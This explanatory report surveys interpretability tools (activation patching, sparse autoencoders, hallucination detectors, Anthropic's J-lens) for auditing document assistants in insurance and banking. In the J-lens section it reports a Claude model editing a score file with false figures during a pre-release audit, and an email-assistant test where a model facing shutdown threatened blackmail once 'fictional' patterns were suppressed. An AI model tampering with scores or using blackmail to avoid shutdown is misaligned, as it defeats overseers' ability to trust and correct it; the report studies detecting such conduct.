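A model keeps a long list of numbers for each token it reads and updates these lists in a series of layers. Researchers call these numbers activations, or internal states. Each layer has two main kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token to another, so a head can copy "21" from the endorsement when the model is about to state the limit. Feed-forward layers process one token at a time and seem to store much of the model's parametric knowledge. Llama 2 7B, an open model from 2023 used in much of this research, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, or 1,024 heads.

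A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from a model's internal states, such as whether an answer is unsupported. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. For example, a probe might detect "21" in the internal states of a model that goes on to answer "30". *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (2026), a study of how models copy a name from the prompt, distinguishes between the presence and use of information, and tests whether changing the information changes the answer.

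Individual numbers in an internal state are hard to interpret, because the same one can respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the state as a much longer list in which only a few entries, called features, are active at once. Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, give the usual training objective, which in words is to minimise

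reconstruction error + α × total feature activity.

The first term keeps the new list accurate enough to rebuild the original state. The second pushes most features towards zero, and α sets the balance between the two. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable thing, such as references to London. Another language model often writes a feature's label from the texts that activate it most strongly, so the label is an informed guess about what the feature does.

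### Activation patching on the endorsement

Activation patching goes beyond observation. Researchers replace an internal state with one from another run and watch whether the answer changes. Golgoon, Filom and Ravi Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, explain the method for readers in finance. On the unoccupied-home example, an auditor would proceed like this:

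1. Give the model the real policy and ask for the limit. It answers "21". Save its internal states.
2. Change 21 to 40 in the endorsement and ask again. It answers "40".
3. Repeat the second run, but replace the output of one attention head with the output saved from the first run.
4. Measure how far the model's scores move back towards "21".
5. Do the same for each of the other heads and feed-forward layers.

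The measure is the score of "21" minus the score of "40" at the point where the model states the limit. The share of the original difference that one component restores is

(patched difference − altered difference) / (original difference − altered difference).

The figures below are invented.

| Run | Score of "21" minus score of "40" | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 4.0 | |
| Altered policy | −4.0 | 0% |
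| Altered policy, head A replaced | 2.0 | 75% |
| Altered policy, head B replaced | −4.0 | 0% |
| Altered policy, feed-forward layer C replaced | −3.2 | 10% |

For head A, the calculation is (2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 75%. Replacing this head's output alone makes the model answer "21" although the policy it was given sets the limit at 40, so head A probably carries most of the information about the limit. Head B has no effect on the answer to this question. The auditor can also patch from the altered run into the original to see whether the correct answer depends on head A or other heads can compensate.

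Step 2 is itself an altered-clause test. If the answer is "21" both times, the auditor knows that the model did not follow the endorsement, and there is no change to trace. If the answer changes, this outside test has shown that it depends on the clause, and patching then locates that dependence inside the model.

Patching every head in Llama 2 7B at a single position requires 1,024 extra runs for one question about one policy. Golgoon and colleagues also describe three checks from earlier research on whether a set of components really explains a behaviour. The components should perform the task about as well as the whole model, include everything the model uses for it, and contain nothing irrelevant. Head A alone, at 75%, would probably fail the first two checks.

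### Two early detectors

Patching is too slow for every live answer, so researchers have looked for internal signals that are quicker to read. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, calculate two scores while the model writes. The context score takes the tenth of the document's tokens that a head attends to most, and measures how similar their internal states are to that of the word being written. The knowledge score measures how much a feed-forward layer changes the model's provisional prediction of the next word. The detector combines them:

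hallucination score = a × knowledge scores − b × context scores

The researchers fit a and b to answers that people have labelled. A high result means the feed-forward layers contributed a lot and the document contributed little.

In Llama 2 7B, 1,006 of the 1,024 attention heads had higher context scores on truthful answers than on hallucinated ones. Sun and colleagues disturbed the heads that specialise in copying and amplified the feed-forward layers linked to hallucination. Both changes disrupted truthful answers more than the same changes to other components did, which is evidence that the link is causal. Sun and colleagues also found that the model more often lost information after attending to the right text than failed to attend to that text.

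Sun and colleagues call the scores intuitive proxies that may not be exact. *LUMINA* (2025) argues that such methods show that the scores correlate with hallucination but don't validate that they measure use of the document. The choice of heads and layers also depends on the model and the data.

Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, use a simpler signal, based on attention alone:

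lookback ratio = attention to the document / (attention to the document + attention to the answer so far)

Both quantities are averages per token. A low ratio means that a head attends mainly to what the model has already written. The researchers calculated the ratio for every head in Llama 2 7B and trained a linear classifier on these ratios. They used 1,000 news summaries and 2,655 answers to questions, in which GPT-4o had marked the hallucinated parts. People agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 97% of a sample of 70.

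The usual measure for such detectors is the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random bad answer as riskier than a random good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. After training on questions, Lookback Lens reached 0.85 on summaries when the researchers marked which stretch of text to judge. When it had to move through the text eight tokens at a time, the AUC fell to 0.66. The second test is closer to live use, where nobody marks the suspicious words in advance.

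Both methods measure how much a model uses the document as a whole. A model that copies "60 days" from clause 7 but overlooks the endorsement still relies heavily on the document, so either method could rate this answer as safe. They are better suited to catching the 30-day answer, which comes from the model's parametric knowledge.

### Copying and recall in later studies

Sparse autoencoders have since improved hallucination detection. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2025) introduces RAGLens, a detector that selects the features most informative about hallucination and adds up their effects. RAGLens did clearly better than ReDeEP on RAGTruth, a set of human-labelled answers that Sun and colleagues also used.

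| Detector | Test | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ReDeEP | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.75 |
| ReDeEP | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.82 |
| RAGLens | RAGTruth, Llama 2 7B | 0.84 |
| RAGLens | RAGTruth, Llama 2 13B | 0.90 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries, marked text, Llama 2 7B | 0.85 |
| Lookback Lens | Summaries, unmarked text, Llama 2 7B | 0.66 |

One feature in a newer Llama model responds to unsupported numbers and dates, such as "at the age of 34" when the document gives no age. It might respond to "30 days" in the unoccupied-home example, where the passages contain only 60 and 21. But ordinary software that searches the passages for each number would also catch that error, with very little effort.

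RAGLens can also use one model's internal states to check text that another model wrote. An insurer could run a small open model on its own computers to check answers from a rented one. This would be useful, but it wouldn't show how the rented model produced those answers.

Other researchers have switched models between copying from the prompt and recalling from memory. Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, put false statements in the prompt, such as that Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, is in the Americas. They measured how the model's internal states differed when the false answer was relevant to the question and when it appeared in an unrelated sentence. In one test, Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, almost always repeated the false answer, but adding this difference to its internal states made it recall the true one in up to 66% of cases.

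Pushing a model towards copying needed a change only a tenth as strong as restoring recall did, and it worked at more places in the prompt. Restoring recall was fragile and could make the text less fluent. This is mildly encouraging for insurers, who want the model to copy. But the models had only one to two billion parameters, and the smallest responded much less in both directions.

*HeadMem* (November 2026) shows that a model may rely on only a few heads to find the relevant text. Switching off 16 of the 1,024 heads in a Llama model lowered its score on 20 long test texts from 82.5 to 54.4. The same experiment lowered a Qwen model's score from 71.5 to 44.1. Switching off random sets of heads typically left the Qwen score at about 64, so most of the loss came from the particular heads chosen.

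These heads match words in the question with words in the text, so they miss evidence that shares no words with the question. The endorsement shares none with the customer's question, so a model with this weakness could miss it even when it is in the prompt, as a keyword search can. Labelling the endorsement "change to the time you can be away" could reduce this risk.

### Anthropic's J-space research

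The studies above mostly examine open models with at most 13 billion parameters. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (6 July 2026) reports experiments on the company's commercial Claude models and introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For every word in the model's vocabulary, the J-lens finds a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can list the words whose patterns are active while the model processes a text.

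Anthropic calls the collection of these patterns the J-space. It holds only a few dozen concepts at once and makes up under 10% of the model's internal activity. It can include steps that appear in neither the question nor the answer. When Claude completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the pattern for "spider" became active before Claude answered "8". When researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6". As with activation patching, the change in the answer shows that the model used the pattern.

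When researchers removed the most active contents of Claude's J-space throughout the text, its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero. The most important result for a document assistant is that Claude could still extract facts from passages about as well as before. The full paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that even the strongest version of this change had essentially no effect on performance on a standard test of finding answers in a passage.

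Copying "21" from the endorsement is similar to that test, so it may not depend on the J-space. An auditor who saw no sign of "21" in the J-lens therefore could not conclude that the model had ignored the endorsement. In another of the paper's experiments, Claude continued a text and broke each line at about the right length, which requires tracking the number of characters, but no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked Claude for the length of a line, the number appeared, and replacing it changed the answer from 46 to 65.

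The J-lens may be more useful for the later steps, such as working out that the endorsement overrides clause 7 and that 25 days exceeds 21, but having the system write out those steps is simpler. Without the J-space, Claude solved mathematics problems much better when it wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, because the text held the intermediate results. A system that quotes the clause and the endorsement and states the comparison similarly puts more of its work where a reviewer can check it.

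Anthropic also presents the J-lens as a way to detect misconduct. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model edited a score file instead of improving the system as it was supposed to. The pattern for "manipulation" was active as it entered the false figures. Detecting this could matter to a bank that lets a model prepare reports, but a wrong limit in an insurance answer is usually a mistake and may not involve a similar pattern.

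Anthropic describes the J-lens as imperfect. The basic version identifies only concepts that correspond to a single token, and the mechanism that selects the J-space's contents is unknown. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, replicated some of the findings on an open model. Anthropic has released code for the core methods, so others can test them on models with public parameters.

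### The two finance papers

Golgoon and colleagues at Discover Financial Services, an American card company and bank, examined GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer model that was already old in 2024. They gave it the task of identifying potential violations of fair lending laws and measured how much each attention head contributed to the score of the right answer. They then used activation patching to test which heads mattered.

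Three attention heads in the last two layers helped the model complete the task, and two others hindered it. The paper showed that bank researchers could find influential heads in a small model on a task designed for the purpose, but it only proposed using the method for compliance monitoring. Finding a few heads in GPT-2 Small also gives little indication of whether an auditor could do the same for a modern model reading a 40-page loan agreement.

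Tatsat and Shater, two quantitative analysts at Barclays who wrote in a personal capacity, ran a broader set of experiments on GPT-2 models and Gemma, with applications in trading, sentiment analysis, credit risk, bias and hallucination. On Gemma, they used sparse autoencoders to find features relevant to financial tasks, then adjusted those features to change the model's output. They say that, to their knowledge, their paper is the first in finance to use a language model's inner workings in this way, although the Discover paper had appeared the year before.

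In the Barclays paper, Tatsat and Shater demonstrated that analysts can apply these tools to financial text. They also proposed that the tools could help banks satisfy regulators' demands for interpretability, which is a much larger claim. A regulator would want to know whether an explanation is right, how often the method fails and whether it works on the model the bank uses. Tatsat and Shater write that mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, is "not yet widely adopted".

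### Who uses these methods

A bank has adopted the method if it relies on an audit of a model's internal mechanisms to approve a system. An experiment published by a bank employee is weaker evidence of adoption, because it shows only that someone at the bank is doing research. Suppliers and consultants also have reasons to present interest in the method as use.

| Kind of evidence | What is public | What it supports |
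|---|---|---|
| Regulators' texts | Expectations on testing and explainability | No clear duty, in the texts discussed earlier, to examine internal computations |
| Validation methods | Tests of answers and of one component at a time | Checks that work without access to a model's internals |
| Bank staff | Papers by analysts at Discover and Barclays | Research on small models |
| Suppliers | Commercial tools and Anthropic's open code | Availability |
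| Consultants and the trade press | Arguments that banks will need these methods | Advocacy |
| Universities | Research on interpreting models for investors | A research programme |

Barclays provides the most visible example from a bank. Besides the paper, Tatsat gave a talk on the subject, and Bochman published notes on the talk in April, titled *Beyond the black box* (2026). Tatsat argued that finance needs such methods because the stakes are high. Tatsat knows the field well, but this advocacy is not evidence that Barclays's validators require an internal audit.

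Latent Space's *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* describes Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools, as "landing real enterprise deployments". Goodfire had raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion, which suggests that investors expect a market for these tools. But its enterprise customers may be outside financial services, or may use the tools for something other than model risk management.

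Deloitte's *Looking inside the LLM*, which includes contributions from Anthropic staff, argues that regulated firms should prepare for interpretability requirements now. It reports that banks cannot examine the code of the general-purpose models they rent, and that some use what it calls surrogate testing. They run standard data through the model, analyse the results statistically and restrict its outputs. These methods do not examine the model's internal mechanisms, and Deloitte warns that they may give incomplete assurance.

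American Banker's *Anthropic cracks Claude's black box open. Banks may benefit* is also cautious about the J-space research, calling the J-lens "not yet a production-grade governance tool for banks". It suggests that once such tools exist, regulators, auditors and risk committees may ask whether a bank used them. A bank could prepare by recording why it relied on outside tests, which would take an afternoon and require no interpretability specialist.

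Academic work adds to the research but doesn't show that model risk managers use it. *The MIT professor giving LLMs a 'brain scan'* reports that Hui Chen has worked since early 2024 on techniques to help investors understand and steer language models. Explaining why a model favours a share is a different problem from making sure it gives an insurer the right clause.

None of these sources documents a named bank or insurer that approved a document assistant based on an audit of the model's internal mechanisms, or that piloted such an audit. Firms seldom publish their validation work, so some may do this privately. The public record supports Tatsat and Shater's description, with far more research and advocacy than demonstrated use.

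### Internal evidence or outcomes

Supporters of internal audits argue that a system can give right answers for unreliable reasons. *From "Understanding Neurons" to Production-Ready Interpretability*, a post submitted to the forum LessWrong, says that a system may look reliable in a narrow test and fail when customers, tools or documents change. The post carries little authority because the forum rejected it automatically under its rule against text written with a language model. The argument is still sound, and the model that always gives the last number in the policy is one such system.

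Anthropic's research provides better evidence. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked as an email assistant and learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It never threatened blackmail, so it would have scored perfectly on a test of its answers alone. But internal patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active while it read the emails, and when the researchers suppressed patterns of this kind, it threatened blackmail some of the time.

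Suppressing internal patterns puts a model in an unnatural state, so the intervention may have caused some of the threats. The experiment still raises a problem for outside tests, because a model that detects an artificial policy might treat it differently from a customer's, much as the models in *Emergent Unfaithfulness* dismissed strange documents as parodies. Realistic limits reduce this risk, but the insurer cannot tell from the answers alone whether they have removed it.

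*When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, a Risk.net article by a former chief regulator, makes the opposing case that governance should focus on actionable outcomes rather than interpretability. It begins with value-at-risk models, which estimate how much a bank could lose on its trading positions. When one performs badly, risk managers can trace the problem to a component, such as an outdated price series, and fix it. Language models can't be broken down in the same way, so looking for the faulty part may be a poor use of a risk manager's time.

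This argument is strong for document assistants, partly because the complete system can be broken into components even if the language model cannot. A validator can change one component at a time to find out whether the search or the language model caused an error. If the language model did, the insurer can replace it or send the question to staff without knowing which attention head failed.

Risk.net has also presented the other side, in a podcast about Tatsat and Shater's method for monitoring AI with mechanistic interpretability. The host of an 80,000 Hours podcast introduced Nanda, a specialist in the field, as someone who still considers it very useful but sees some risk that people will rely on it too much, as if it could solve the whole problem.

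The case for outcome testing is stronger for a question such as "Did the endorsement determine the answer?" Testers can change the endorsement and see whether the answer changes. This tests the question directly, on the system customers use, and gives a result that a claims expert can understand. Internal evidence is most valuable when testers have not thought of the right question. If patching showed that a model retrieved whichever number came last, testers could add an unrelated endorsement at the end of each test policy. They could then run the same test on every later model, including those they cannot inspect.

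The supplier is often better able to examine a model's internal mechanisms than the firm using it. Anthropic, for example, can examine Claude before release with full access and specialist staff, and thousands of firms could benefit from one investigation. An insurer could ask a supplier what it examined, which version of the model it tested, and whether the work covered answering questions from documents.

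### Obstacles to an internal audit

The first obstacle is access to the model's internals. Patching requires reading and replacing internal states during the computation, but a firm that rents a model usually receives only text and perhaps a few token scores. Running an open model provides the access but makes the firm responsible for the computers, security and updates. Choosing a less accurate model only because validators can inspect it would be a mistake if that model misread more endorsements.

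Findings about one model may also not apply to another. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. For one hallucinated word, the values at matching positions had a correlation of 0.04. The ratio for head 13 in layer 30 was near its maximum in the Llama model and close to zero in the Mistral model. Other hallucinated words showed the same mismatch.

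*HeadMem* found that the retrieval heads in Llama and Qwen differ in how they work as well as where they are. Llama's attend to what comes immediately after a matching word, while Qwen's attend to the matching word itself. An audit report that names the important heads would therefore be out of date once the supplier replaced the model, and possibly after a smaller update.

Detectors transfer better than lists of heads, though not reliably. When Chuang and colleagues trained Lookback Lens on Llama 2 7B and applied it to the 13B version, its AUC on summaries was 0.74, compared with 0.84 for a detector trained on the larger model. *InterpDetect* (2025) reports that signals from a 0.6-billion-parameter model transferred effectively to larger ones. Bar-Shalom and colleagues designed their monitor to ignore the order of the heads. In tests on 16 models and six datasets, it beat the best alternative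 by up to 14 AUC points on models it had not been trained on, and added less than 8% overhead to text generation.

These detectors also have trouble with new kinds of text, according to *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025). RAGLens, for example, scored 0.64 on text written from structured data when it was trained on summaries, compared with 0.85 when it was trained on that task. An insurer would need labelled answers about its own policies before trusting any of these detectors, and it could use the same answers to evaluate an ordinary judge model.

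Finally, auditors have no agreed standard for deciding whether, for example, one head restoring 75% of the difference is enough, or on how many policies the result must hold. A detector's AUC doesn't provide a pass mark either, because the number of false alarms depends on how common bad answers are.

RAGLens had a balanced accuracy of 76% on RAGTruth with Llama 2 7B. Suppose it caught 76% of bad answers and passed 76% of good ones, and that 4% of an assistant's answers were bad. Out of 10,000 answers, it would flag

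0.76 × 400 + 0.24 × 9,600 = 304 + 2,304 = 2,608.

Only about 12% of the flagged answers would be bad. Staff would have to check more than a quarter of all answers to find 304 bad ones, and the detector would miss another 96. An insurer could still use the score to decide which answers to review first, but a low score would not prove that an answer came from the policy.
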